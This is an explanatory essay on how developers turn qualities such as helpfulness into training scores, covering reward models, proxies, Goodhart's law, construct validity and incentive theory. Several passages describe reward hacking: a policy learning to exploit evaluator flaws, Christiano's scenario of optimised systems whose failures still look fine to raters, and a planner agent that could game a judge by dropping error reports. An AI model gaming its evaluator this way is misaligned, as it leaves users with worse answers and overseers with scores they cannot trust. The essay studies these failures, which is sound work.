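# Turning complex qualities into training targets, and the stand-in measures that replace them

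## What it means to train a system towards a quality

Developers often train AI systems towards complex qualities such as helpfulness, good prose or sound medical advice. People recognise these qualities with varying success, but no instrument measures them directly. Because training requires a number, developers record something easier to measure, such as which of two answers a person preferred, and use it in place of the quality. This substitute is called a stand-in measure, or proxy. A system trained on a proxy may acquire the quality itself or only what the proxy measures, and it can be hard to tell which.

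### From helpfulness to a score

Suppose a company wants its language model, a program that responds to text with text, to give helpful answers. A tenant asks what to do about a landlord who has kept the deposit. The model can produce thousands of different answers, and to train it, the company needs a score for each one, with higher scores for more helpful answers. Nobody can determine that score from the text alone, because it depends on whether the law in the answer applies where the tenant lives, whether the tenant can follow the steps, and whether the tenant gets the deposit back some weeks later.

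So the company hires annotators to read pairs of answers and mark the one they find more helpful. It then fits a second model, called a reward model, to these marks. The reward model takes a question and an answer and returns one number, and the company adjusts it until the answers that annotators preferred tend to get higher numbers than the answers they rejected. The original language model is called the policy while it is being trained. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes a two-step procedure in which developers first train the reward model on the pooled preferences of many crowdworkers, and then train the language model to get high scores from it. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

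The rule that turns comparisons into scores is older than the computers that now apply it. As Nathan Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, of his course on RLHF, explains, it goes back to a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same question, then

probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, a lead of one point gives about 73 per cent, and a lead of two points gives about 88 per cent. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so a score of 3 is meaningful only in comparison with the score of another answer to the same question.

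Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. In one common form, the policy writes several answers to the same question, and the reward model scores each one. The training procedure compares each score with the average for that question, then changes the policy's internal settings to make answers like the above-average ones more probable and answers like the others less so. It repeats this over many questions. The calculation doesn't take into account why an answer scored well, so if answers with bulleted lists get higher scores, the policy will produce more bulleted lists, whether or not they help anyone.

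A reward model is one kind of evaluator, which is any model or procedure that scores an output. The company could instead use a judge, a language model instructed in ordinary words to grade an answer or choose between two. It could also give the judge a rubric, a written list of weighted criteria. A rubric for the tenant's question might award three points for naming the deadline by which the landlord must reply, two for suggesting a written demand, and five for not citing any nonexistent law. The judge checks the criteria one by one, and the points add up to the score. As before, training then makes the policy more likely to write high-scoring answers.

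### Tasks with a checkable answer

Some tasks need none of this because the model's output can be checked directly. A few lines of code can compare its answer to 17 times 23 with 391, and a developer can run a program it wrote against a set of tests. According to Lambert, developers use preferences when there is no right answer, such as when judging which of two explanations is clearer or which tone is kinder. His own example is a pair of short poems about an optimistic goldfish, from two different models. There is no answer key for which is better, but people can still choose between them. Lambert says developers collect comparisons because judging is far easier than writing, so an annotator who could not write a good poem may still pick out the better of two.

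The two sorts of task are not sharply divided. Lambert describes a training example in which the user asks for a description of the ocean in lowercase letters only. Code can easily check that the letters are lowercase, but it cannot check whether the description is good. Likewise, a program's tests cover only the cases their author thought of, so a program can pass them all and still fail its users. It seems better to ask how much of the developer's goal the check covers. The check covers practically all of it for a sum, a good deal for a well-tested program, and very little for helpfulness.

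Reinforcement learning was developed on tasks where success is easy to check. Lambert and colleagues trace it to control theory, where engineers could state the goal exactly, such as minimising the energy a physical system uses over a run. Its theoretical guarantees apply to settings like these, where the reward is a fixed formula. Developers who applied the method to language also adopted some of its assumptions, including that every preference and goal can be quantified and that a higher score corresponds to better behaviour. Neither assumption is obviously true of helpfulness. Lambert and colleagues prefer the term "reward model" because it describes a target for optimisation and doesn't imply an accurate picture of human values.

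### Three gaps

Along the way from the quality to the trained policy there are three places where the quality can drop out.

One gap lies between the quality and what the developer records. The annotator sees two answers on a screen, and the tenant's deposit is weeks away. If one answer cites a law confidently and wrongly, the annotator may well prefer it. The record also contains much besides the quality. According to Lambert, the single number compresses helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste, together with the annotator's psychology and culture and the interface in which the annotator worked. Hiring more annotators does not help much here, since people who work under the same limits will tend to make the same mistakes. (Psychologists discuss this gap under the heading of construct validity, which asks whether a measure responds to the property it claims to measure.)

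Even if every annotator chose correctly every time, the reward model could still learn the wrong rule, because it has only a finite number of choices to learn from and many different rules fit them. If the better answers are also mostly the longer ones, a rule that favours length fits nearly as well as a rule that favours correct advice. Length is then a shortcut, a feature that goes with high quality in the data but does not make an answer good. Developers usually test a reward model by setting some pairs aside and counting how often it ranks them as the annotators did. A model that relies on length can do well on this test, because the better answers are mostly longer in those pairs too. Lambert calls such accuracy "a proxy for a proxy". It measures agreement with annotators, while the developer cares about the final policy. A judge with a rubric is not fitted to past choices, but it can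 go wrong in a similar way, since it may apply a word such as "clear" differently from the person who wrote the criterion.

The remaining gap is between the outputs on which the developer checked the evaluator and the outputs that the trained policy produces. Developers check an evaluator on answers that exist before training, and training then shifts the policy towards whatever answers score highest. An evaluator can therefore pass a fair check and still train the policy towards the wrong answers. Suppose an evaluator is right about almost everything but gives very high scores to answers that open by praising the question, and one answer in a thousand does so. The flaw hardly affects the results of the check. In training, however, those rare answers receive the highest scores, so the policy produces more of them, and after enough rounds they may make up most of what it writes.

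The distinction is useful because the gaps need different fixes. More comparisons make it harder for a reward model to rely on a shortcut, but they don't address confident errors that annotators cannot spot. In *Building less-flawed metrics*, Manheim (2023) makes a related distinction for academia, medicine and public policy between choosing metrics that match the goal and limiting their perverse effects in use. Outsiders can seldom tell where a loss occurred in a commercial AI system. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, but Lambert observes that the link from training data to behaviour remains largely unaudited.

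### The same problem in human institutions

People ran into these difficulties long before anyone trained a language model. In a 1975 article on monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a pattern found in past statistics tends to break down once someone uses it to control something. The better-known wording, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure, comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish several ways a measure can fail when it is used as a target, and note that the American psychologist Donald Campbell arguably has an earlier claim to the idea.

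Campbell's version concerns public life. He held that the more people use a quantitative indicator to make social decisions, the more it invites corruption and distorts the processes it should monitor. One of his examples was school tests, which may be valuable indicators while teachers aim at general competence but lose that value once the scores become the goal of teaching. In another, from Soviet industry, nail factories made the largest nails when planners judged output by weight and the smallest when they judged it by number. Campbell thought that using several indicators, all admittedly imperfect, might relieve the problem, though he knew of a colleague who doubted it. He did not conclude that officials should stop measuring.

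Jerome Ravetz had come close to the same thought in 1971, in a book on the social problems of science. He argued that when a task's goals are complex, sophisticated or subtle, the skilled people who carry it out can satisfy its formal requirements while pursuing their own ends. Anyone can see when a nail factory makes nails of the wrong size, but hardly anyone except the person doing the work may be able to tell when a subtle goal has been missed.

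In *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, an update of a 1975 article, the management scholar Steven Kerr (1995) describes an insurance company that wanted its staff to pay surgical claims accurately. The company measured accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Customers who received too little complained, while those who received too much usually kept quiet. New employees soon learned the informal rule, "When in doubt, pay it out!" Complaints had become the stand-in for accuracy, and staff drifted towards overpaying, an error that complaints rarely revealed. Kerr blames, among other things, a fascination with "objective" criteria. He writes that simple numerical standards may work in the highly predictable parts of an organisation, but elsewhere they are likely to displace the goal.

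*On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B* (Boettger and Greer, 1994) disputes that this was folly. It argues that modern organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that an apparently inconsistent reward can then be sensible. The objection has some force, because a mismatch between the reward and the stated aim does not prove that somebody made a mistake. But it helps an AI developer less than it helps a manager. Kerr himself allows that some employees will care about doing their job well whatever the rewards. A language model may pick up a similar care from the human writing it learned from, but reinforcement learning does nothing to preserve that care where it lowers the score.

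People who use a measure can come to treat it as the thing it measures, even when nobody is exploiting it. Research on management accounting calls this mistake surrogation. For example, a manager whose task is to raise customer satisfaction begins to believe that the survey score is customer satisfaction. Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and William Tayler, who coined the term, found that managers did this more when their pay depended on the measure, but that the tendency persisted without the incentive. Later experiments by Tayler and others found it even when managers had only been given a measure, with no pay attached. An AI developer who watches a reward score rise every day is in much the same position, and may be slow to ask whether the answers have improved.

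### "You get what you measure"

Paul Christiano applied this older worry to AI in the first part of *What failure looks like* (2019), titled "You get what you measure". In his example, anyone who wants to persuade a voter, Bob, to vote for Alice can try many approaches and keep whatever works, because the result is easy to measure and comes soon. Trial and error does not work in this way for helping Bob find out whether he *should* vote for Alice. Christiano lists further pairs, such as improving people's reported satisfaction with life versus helping them live well, and reducing reported crime versus preventing crime. In each pair, the measurable goal is already easier to pursue. He argues that machine learning will widen the difference because it can search through enormous numbers of strategies for the ones that score well.

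Christiano expects people to notice and improve bad proxies for a while. But as the systems become more complex, improving the proxies becomes too hard for unaided human reasoning and itself requires trial and error, again towards something measurable. Police forces might then lower the number of complaints by suppressing them, much as Kerr's insurance clerks avoided complaints by overpaying. There may be no clear point at which people agree that things have gone wrong.

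This forecast rests on analogy, and the essay offers no experiment to support it. In the discussion below the post, Carl Shulman objected that the slow decline would not last, because people with fairly well-behaved AI would use it to make better AI and undo much of the damage. Christiano wrote there that his median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. The narrower claim, that hard training on a measurable substitute pulls a system away from the quality behind it, does not depend on the forecast, and researchers can test it on a single model. Christiano also described in the discussion how such a failure might look from outside. If developers trained a system to take actions that lead to videos people rate as acceptable, he thought the videos would still look fine when things had gone badly wrong.

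## Saying what the quality is

Christiano's imagined videos look fine to the people who rate them, so calling them failures requires an account, separate from the ratings, of what the videos were supposed to do. Developers need such an account before they choose a measure. Social scientists call the property it describes a construct, meaning something researchers can't observe directly and have to infer from things they can. Jacobs and Wallach (2019) apply this vocabulary to computer systems in *Measurement and Fairness*, and argue that computer scientists tend to treat a construct and its measure as one thing, and so have trouble noticing when the two differ.

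Jacobs and Wallach show that even a person's height needs defining. Somebody has to decide whether shoes and hair count, and for a wheelchair user who needs a kitchen worktop, sitting height matters more than standing height. Defining helpfulness involves more such decisions. The company with the tenant's question has to say which dimensions (components of the quality, such as accuracy or clarity) it cares about, whose needs count (the landlord may be in the right), and in what setting people will read the answer. It also has to say which faults count against an answer and whether any of them ruins it outright. Otherwise, its annotators will make these decisions one by one, and probably not all in the same way.

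### Why qualities resist definition

A quality can be hard to define for at least five reasons, which call for different remedies. One is that most qualities have several dimensions that can vary separately. Socioeconomic status, in an example from Jacobs and Wallach, depends on income, wealth, education and occupation, so a measure based on income alone ranks a wealthy artist who earns little too low. Likewise, an answer to the tenant can be accurate but unreadable. A fuller list of dimensions helps, but someone still has to decide how much weight to give each one.

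What counts as good also depends on the context. In *The Limits of Data*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) describes adapting his written comments to each student's essay. He can comment on originality if a paper tries to be original, or on rigour if it tries to explain a bit of Aristotle. He can concentrate on the writing for a future journalist, and on how ethical theories apply in practice for a nursing student. A single list of criteria would serve these students badly. A developer can define the quality for a narrower context, such as questions about deposits in one country, but that definition covers fewer cases.

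Clarification cannot settle some disagreements about a quality. Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, imagined a championship in a game like skittles, with no points or official judges, where the champions are whoever plays best. One team relies on speed, others on direction or spin, and each team's supporters believe their side plays best and try to convert everyone else. Gallie thought "art" and "democracy" work like this. People use such a concept to praise an achievement with several parts, they can reasonably rank the parts differently, and new circumstances can change what counts as success. Each party knows that others use the word differently and defends its own use against theirs.

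Gallie argued that the teams are playing the same game, rather than different games under one name, as long as they all took their styles from the same model, a team or tradition whose play they all accept as the way to play. This is a useful check on annotators. Two annotators who admire the same answers for different features really disagree about what "helpful" means, but if they mean unrelated things by it, they need two words. Pennanen (2021), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, finds Gallie's thesis obscure and thinks this has led to diverging interpretations. Still, the thesis seems to fit some professional qualities. Bowker (2026), in *When I say essentially contested concept*, applies it to medical education, where committees argue over "competence" and "professionalism" and rarely agree.

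Fairness is the main example in Jacobs and Wallach. The program COMPAS scores defendants in the United States for their risk of reoffending. Angwin and other journalists showed that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. Northpointe, the company behind it, replied that a high score meant the same probability of reoffending in both groups. Later papers proved that a score like this cannot meet both standards when the groups' rates of reoffending differ. The two sides disagreed about values, so better statistics could not settle the matter. Jacobs and Wallach ask designers to state which understanding of fairness they are measuring, even if such a dispute is unresolved.

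Experts may also recognise a quality without being able to state the rules they follow. Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell", giving the example that people can pick out a familiar face in a crowd but can't explain how. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes a similar problem with a personality questionnaire's "psychopathic deviate" scale. Hunters who had carelessly shot someone scored high on it, as did professional actors. High scorers were also more likely to drop out of school and, among nurses, to be unafraid of mental patients. Any clinician who knew the questionnaire would have guessed all of this, but Cronbach and Meehl challenge the reader to write a brief description that covers both "trigger-happy hunters and Broadway actors". Literary taste is similarly hard to describe. Developers can ask experts to judge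 examples instead of writing rules, but the judgements alone don't show what the experts were responding to.

A good answer also has to be free of faults, and nobody can list all the possible faults. The rubric for the tenant's question awarded five points for not citing a nonexistent law. An answer could earn those points and still cite a real law that parliament repealed last year, or advise the tenant to take the landlord's furniture as security. Developers can add each fault to the list once somebody has seen it, but a policy in training keeps producing new answers, and some of them may have faults that nobody has seen before.

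### Construct validity

Psychologists met these difficulties when they tested people for anxiety or intelligence. An employer can check a test meant to predict sales against later sales, but there is no equivalent figure for anxiety. Cronbach and Meehl addressed such cases, where neither an outside standard nor an agreed list of contents adequately defines the property. The tester then has to establish construct validity, which means showing that the scores reflect that property and not something else.

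Cronbach and Meehl's method starts from the idea that a construct gets its meaning from a "nomological network", the laws connecting it to other things. In their hypothetical example, a new test correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one.) The test might measure anxiety or academic ambition. It also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims, so ambition is an unlikely explanation. The argument depends on people accepting the same network. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" for open assault and another includes repressed hostility, the same evidence may persuade one that a test works and the other that it doesn't.

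Validity is a matter of degree, and a tester can sometimes put rough limits on it. Suppose someone defines creativity as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. The square of a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so at least 16 per cent of the reliable variation in the creativity scores is irrelevant to creativity. If the creativity test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires some creativity, 36 per cent is a tentative lower limit for the relevant share. The relevant share is then between 36 and 84 per cent.

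A measure can end up better than the judgement that first supported it. People first trusted the thermometer because it agreed with their sense of hot and cold. Its readings then proved more regular than the sensation, and physicists eventually explained why, so nobody now corrects a thermometer by touch. An evaluator might likewise become better than its annotators' judgement, but developers would need evidence beyond the annotators' choices to know that it had. Cronbach and Meehl also recall a distinction about coaching that applies closely to reinforcement learning. A test whose scores rise with coaching is a valid measure of pupils' intellectual functioning in school if the coaching improves that functioning, but a poor one if it improves only their test-taking.

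Cronbach and Meehl treated content and predictive validity as separate from construct validity, while Jacobs and Wallach count both among the seven aspects of construct validity. Five of the seven matter most here, and one case from American health care illustrates nearly all of them. Hospitals use software that is supposed to find the patients with the greatest needs, so that they can be offered extra care. Many versions instead predict which patients will cost the most, assuming that costs reflect needs. Obermeyer and colleagues examined one such model.

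A measure has content validity if it covers the whole construct and nothing else. Costs have poor content validity because they depend on a patient's access to care as well as on illness. A measure has convergent validity if its scores agree with other measures of the same construct. This agreement is weak evidence if the other measures share the same flaw. For example, two crime-risk scores that both count arrests will tend to agree, and both will miss crimes that led to no arrest. A measure has discriminant validity if its scores don't vary with things they shouldn't. Only 18 per cent of the patients that the model identified were Black, although racial disparities in health would suggest the opposite pattern.

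Predictive validity is whether the scores predict related facts that did not go into them. Black and white patients with similar predicted costs differed in health, so the scores did not mean the same thing for both groups. Consequential validity concerns what happens when people act on the scores. Patients who already had poor access to care were less likely to get the extra help. The usual test of a predictive model would not have revealed these problems, since accurate predictions of cost can still be wrong about needs. The other two aspects of validity are whether the scores look plausible and whether they support known hypotheses about the construct.

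These checks mean little unless the measure is reliable, meaning that it gives the same result when repeated. Jacobs and Wallach cite Tim Clifford, an experienced New York teacher who scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next on a statistical model of teacher effectiveness. His teaching is unlikely to have changed that much. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies this framework to language models used as judges, connecting random errors with reliability and systematic errors with validity. Averaging repeated scores reduces random error, but not the error from a judge that consistently misreads the question.

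### Whether everything can be measured

Some writers are more confident about measurement. The American psychologist Edward Thorndike declared in 1918 that whatever exists at all exists in some amount. In *How to Measure Anything*, the consultant Douglas Hubbard defines measurement as a reduction of uncertainty, based on observation and expressed in numbers. By that standard, even a rough survey measures the quality of a clinic's care if it leaves the managers less unsure about it. Thorndike still left room for description, since he wanted people to know a thing's quality as well as its quantity. Hubbard also accepts that a measurement may leave much uncertainty in place, and that its value depends on the decisions it can improve.

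The psychologist Joel Michell objects to the assumption that psychological attributes are quantities. Michell (1997), in *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology*, separates the scientific task of showing that an attribute is a quantity from the instrumental task of building procedures to estimate it. In his view, psychologists built the procedures without first showing that there was a quantity to estimate. Michell (2008), in *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?*, calls the field pathological because psychometricians accept its central hypothesis, that the attributes are quantities, without seriously testing it and hardly notice that it is a hypothesis. He partly blames a popular 1946 definition that counts assigning numerals to things by a rule as measurement. He also thinks psychologists wanted the prestige and research money of the quantitative sciences.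 But he would drop the charge against anyone who openly treated the hypothesis as provisional, and he cites without objection the view that ranking people is enough for many purposes.

Whether scores express a quantity or only an order affects training. Suppose three answers to a question score 1, 2 and 6. The average is 3, so the middle answer is below average and training makes answers like it less likely. If the scores were 1, 5 and 6, the order would be the same, but the average would be 4 and training would make answers like the middle one more likely. The ranking alone isn't enough to determine which set of scores is right. A reward model gets the distances between scores from the Bradley-Terry formula, which has the same general form as some of the models Michell criticises. Those distances reflect how likely people are to prefer one answer to another, not how much better it is, so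 an answer that almost everyone slightly prefers will still score much higher.

*Scientific Measurement* defends psychological measurement by arguing that the methods of the Danish statistician Georg Rasch test whether one variable dominates people's responses, whereas adding up ratings assumes it. Michell doubts that a good fit to such a model proves much, because test makers typically discard the items that fit badly, and with enough effort they can find items to fit any model. In *Is Quantitative Measurement in the Human Sciences Doomed?*, Larroulet Philippi (2024) reviews the comparison that optimists draw with temperature. Scientists established temperature as a quantity over centuries, by improving their instruments and making predictions that came out approximately right, rather than through a single test. He finds no good reason in Michell's argument for optimists to give up, but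 says that the burden now lies with them. It seems similarly fair for a developer to assume provisionally that helpfulness comes in amounts, while trusting the order of the scores more than the distances between them.

Nguyen writes about what judgements lose when people turn them into data. He gives every student essay written comments and a letter grade. Deans and employers who have never met him can understand the grade, and a university can average thousands of grades, because a grade omits whatever depended on the student, the paper and the months he and the student spent in class together. He thinks this loss is unavoidable, since strangers can only share data that don't depend on context they lack.

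Nguyen once asked a researcher who was developing AI to make "good art" how the team measured it, and the researcher said they used Netflix data on engagement hours. When Nguyen objected, the researcher replied that the team would gladly use any large dataset with a better definition of good art. Nguyen thinks it very unlikely that one will ever exist. He does not want people to stop using data, however. He grants that standardisation makes large datasets possible, that public metrics are a powerful tool against bias and corruption, and that trusting local experts can allow corruption.

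Stephen Downes, a writer on learning and technology, replies that the trade applies only to data pooled from many people and contexts, and that data about one person in one context can keep the nuance. *The Bondage of Data Tyranny*, which mostly sides with Nguyen, adds that society needs to sort people into some categories. Downes has a point, but Nguyen's argument still applies to a reward model trained on the pooled choices of many crowdworkers. A rubric that a doctor writes for one patient's question could keep much more context.

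### A good answer to a patient's question

Suppose a developer wants to define "a good answer to a patient's question", and one of the patients asks whether she can take ibuprofen for her back while she is on blood-pressure tablets. Ibuprofen can raise blood pressure, and together with some of these tablets it can harm the kidneys. The developer decides that the definition is for adults without medical training who are writing from home, where nobody can examine them, and who want to know what to do next. The quality might then have these dimensions:

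| Dimension | What it requires here | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | True statements about ibuprofen and blood pressure | Whether they answer her question |
| Completeness | The main risks, including those to the kidneys | Which risk matters most for her |
| Fit to the patient | Attention to her age, illnesses and other medicines | Facts that she didn't mention and the answer didn't ask about |
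| Clarity | Advice she can follow tonight | Whether the advice is right |
| Honesty about uncertainty | An admission that the answer depends on which tablets she takes | Whether she can act on so cautious an answer |
| Urgency | The symptoms for which she should see a doctor at once | The cost of alarming people who are well |
| Tone | Respect for her worry | Whether kindness makes bad advice more convincing |

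All seven describe the answer, and none covers what happens to her back or kidneys afterwards. The definition would also change with the reader, since a pharmacist asking the same question would want doses and mechanisms. One choice is contested in Gallie's sense. Some doctors would tell her what to take, others would explain the options and let her decide, and both could defend their approach as good care. The developer has to pick one approach or say when each applies. A list of faults would also need regular additions, since an answer could meet every requirement in the table and still recommend a product that contains ibuprofen under another name.

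A developer can test a definition this specific by checking its predictions. Doctors who grade the answers independently should mostly agree with the scores, and the scores should not rise just because an answer is longer or friendlier. Patients who read high-scoring answers should choose a safe painkiller more often than patients who read low-scoring ones. If a clinic starts using the system, its patients should not stop reporting symptoms that need an examination.

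### A judge that counted corrections as errors

A small mismatch between the quality being measured and the wording of a judge's instructions can reverse the meaning of a result. In *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, Rodrigues (2026) re-examines his own experiments on hallucination, the tendency of language models to make false or unsupported statements. Three AI agents, each a language model with its own role, planned a trip together. Rodrigues had deliberately given the booking agent the wrong destination. In some trials the agents exchanged no messages, and in others each agent saw everything its teammates wrote.

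A judge listed which of six true facts about the trip each output contradicted, and was told to count any incompatible statement. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the agents, the share of contradicted facts was 0.289 without messages and 0.554 with full sharing. Rodrigues interpreted this as contamination, with one agent's error spreading to the others. He had already made this claim in a preprint based on earlier runs.

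The construct was how often an agent asserts a falsehood, but the judge was counting how often an output contained anything that contradicted a reference fact. If a planner writes that the booking record lists Lisbon but the task says Barcelona, it has caught a mistake, and the judge counts the sentence as a hallucination. The judge's count is therefore a sum:

wrong values mentioned = wrong values asserted + wrong values only reported

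Sharing messages gives agents more of their teammates' mistakes to report, so it can raise the total even if no agent adopts a mistake. The judge's miscounting therefore increased with message sharing, which was the variable in the experiment. The comparison would have stayed roughly intact if the judge had miscounted equally often in both conditions.

Rodrigues had three judges from three companies relabel 1,832 saved outputs, distinguishing wrong values that an agent asserted from those it only reported. For the Haiku agents, the rate of asserted wrong values was 0.125 without messages and 0.104 with full sharing, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. The rate of wrong values that were only reported rose from 0.148 to 0.369. According to the majority of the judges, 49 of the 50 outputs that the planner and the advisor wrote with full sharing attributed the wrong destination to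 someone else, and none asserted it. When Rodrigues counted every mention, as the original judge had done, the new labels showed most of the old increase, so a more capable judge asked the same question would not have helped much. Rodrigues withdrew the contamination claim.

The new labels also come from language models, and no human has checked them. The main comparison includes only ten trials with full sharing, all from one experimental set-up, and the agents had instructions to flag discrepancies, which encourages them to report errors. In later trials with Claude models as judges, sharing lowered the rate of asserted errors when both judges had to agree for an error to count, but raised it slightly when one judge was enough, so some errors may have spread. The case is stronger evidence that the original judge confused reports with assertions than that no agent adopted a teammate's mistake.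 If a developer had trained the agents to lower the original judge's count, the planner could have improved its score by leaving out the sentence about Lisbon.

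## Choosing what to record

Rodrigues could correct his result because he had saved everything his agents wrote. A company that has kept only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for each answer cannot do the same, because no later analysis will show whether the tenant recovered the deposit. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) call choosing what to predict perhaps the most important decision in building a prediction algorithm. The same is probably true of training a language model, because the evaluator can only learn from what somebody recorded.

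### Five kinds of record

Suppose the company has defined what makes an answer to a tenant helpful. It could log what users do, such as clicking the thumbs-up or asking the same question again. It could look for administrative records, which institutions keep for their own purposes, such as a tribunal's decisions on deposits. It could pay a lawyer to write model answers and count how many words the policy's answers share with them. Or it could pay lay people or housing lawyers to rate the answers.

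| Record | Cost | Speed | Coverage | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour logs | Almost nothing | Minutes | Every user who reacts | Faults that users don't notice at the time |
| Administrative records | Little, if they exist | Months or years | Everyone who reaches the institution | People who never reach it |
| Overlap with reference texts | High at first, then nothing | Instant | Questions with a model answer | Good answers in other words |
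| Ratings by lay people | Pence per answer | Days | Almost any question | Errors that take knowledge or effort to find |
| Ratings by experts | Many times more | Weeks | A small sample | Whatever happens after the user reads the answer |

The tribunal's decisions come closest to what the tenant wants, but they exclude everyone who gave up on the deposit, including those who gave up because of a bad answer. They also arrive too late to train this month's model.

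Overlap with a reference text is a less objective measure than it looks. In *On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback* (2022), annotators explained the factual errors in machine-written summaries and then corrected the summaries. On a common overlap score, where 100 means two texts use the same words, corrected summaries from different annotators averaged 71.8, while explanations from different annotators averaged 30.5. Some of that difference may reflect real disagreement about the errors, but people also explain the same error in different words, and a policy scored this way would lose points for doing so.

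The reference may not be especially good either. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) had crowdworkers rate answers from four language models alongside the reference texts from three datasets, which included professionally written news summaries. The references ranked third of the five sources on average, and last among raters who had first checked the texts for errors. The margins were small, but a policy that learned to imitate those references would not have pleased the raters more.

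### Why the easy measure tends to win

The most obvious reason is the cost of each label. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) note in *Beyond the Binary* that developers usually collect only one person's choice for each pair of outputs. The researchers wanted several people's choices, but thought it too expensive to annotate existing datasets again. Hosking and colleagues paid 30 pence for an overall rating of two answers and 60 pence for checking both against a list of errors.

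Speed matters because developers train many versions of a model and want to compare them. A team that gets thumbs-up data the same afternoon can try dozens of changes before the tribunal decides one case. The thumbs-up data will therefore influence far more decisions, even if the tribunal's record is better.

Developers also sensibly favour measures on which raters agree, but this can mislead them. Statisticians usually express agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The crowdworkers that Hosking and colleagues hired reached 0.94 on whether an answer refused the request, but only 0.64 on whether it contained factual errors, which take more work to spot than refusals. A developer who kept only the criteria with high agreement would keep refusals and drop accuracy, although accuracy probably matters more to the tenant.

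Finally, some measures are easier to defend. Kerr's managers liked "objective" criteria, and the makers of health-care software had similar reasons for predicting costs. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, insurance claims record costs well, while there is no single precise way to measure health. The Society of Actuaries judged the accuracy of the ten most widely used algorithms of this type by how well they predicted costs. A company could therefore defend predicting costs by pointing to an industry standard, but it would have had to justify every illness it included in its own measure of health.

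These are all legitimate reasons. A measure that is easy to collect and roughly tracks the quality may well be better than an excellent one that is impractical to collect. But that tradeoff changes when someone attaches a strong reward to the easier measure.

### Ten hours and two tasks

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) developed an economic model in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* to explain why employers so often pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output. One of their examples was a dispute about paying teachers according to pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills on the test.

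Suppose a teacher has ten hours a week to divide between basic skills, which the test measures, and writing, which it doesn't. She is content to work ten hours for her salary and doesn't mind how she divides them. Pupils need some of both, so let the value of her work be

value = √(hours on basic skills × hours on writing)

If the teacher is on a fixed salary, the head teacher can ask her to spend five hours on basic skills and five on writing, and the value is √(5 × 5) = 5. If the school adds a bonus for test scores, an hour on basic skills earns her extra money for the same effort as an hour on writing, so she moves all ten hours to basic skills. The value falls to √(10 × 0) = 0. A tiny bonus has the same effect as a large one, and the value is still zero if the bonus leads her to work twelve hours.

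Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a general version of this, using the example of a building contractor. The customer can measure the contractor's punctuality but not their care. If the work is worthless without care, and the contractor minds only how much effort the job takes in total, the best contract pays a fixed sum with no bonus.

Most teachers care how they spend their time, which makes the result less extreme. Suppose this teacher would spend two hours on basic skills and eight on writing without a bonus, and each pound of bonus per hour of basic skills moves one hour from writing to basic skills.

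| Bonus per hour of basic skills | Hours on basic skills | Hours on writing | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| £0 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| £3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| £6 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| £8 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

A modest bonus now helps, because she was neglecting basic skills. Doubling the bonus returns the value of her teaching to where it started, even before the school subtracts its cost, and a slightly larger bonus ruins her teaching. Her hours on basic skills rise in every row, and test scores presumably rise with them, so a head teacher who saw only the scores would choose £8.

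Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that an employer should reward a task less strongly when the other tasks competing for the same attention are harder to measure. If the tasks help each other, the employer should instead reward it more strongly. For example, if pupils who know their basic skills are easier to teach to write, the school should pay a larger bonus for basic skills. Employers can also divide the work, giving the measurable tasks to one person and the rest to another. The article's evidence is mostly examples that are consistent with the model. Franchisees of fast-food chains, for instance, keep at least 90 per cent of their sales, while the managers of similar company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit incentive. Other explanations might fit this difference as well.

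The analogy is loose, since a language model has no working week. But an answer has limited room, and a paragraph that reassures the tenant takes the place of one that explains the deadline. If the evaluator can detect only the reassurance, training that makes reassurance more likely may therefore make explanation less likely. A developer has to find out for each pair of dimensions whether they compete in this way or help each other. Clarity and accuracy might well improve together, since mistakes are easier to spot in a clear answer.

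### Health costs in place of health needs

The software used to find the neediest patients by predicting their costs is unusually well documented, because Obermeyer and colleagues had the algorithm's scores, the data behind them, and records of what happened to the patients. They studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary-care patients at a large teaching hospital between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm predicted each year's costs from the previous year's insurance claims and did not use the patient's race. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for a programme of extra care, and referred those above the 55th to their doctors for consideration.

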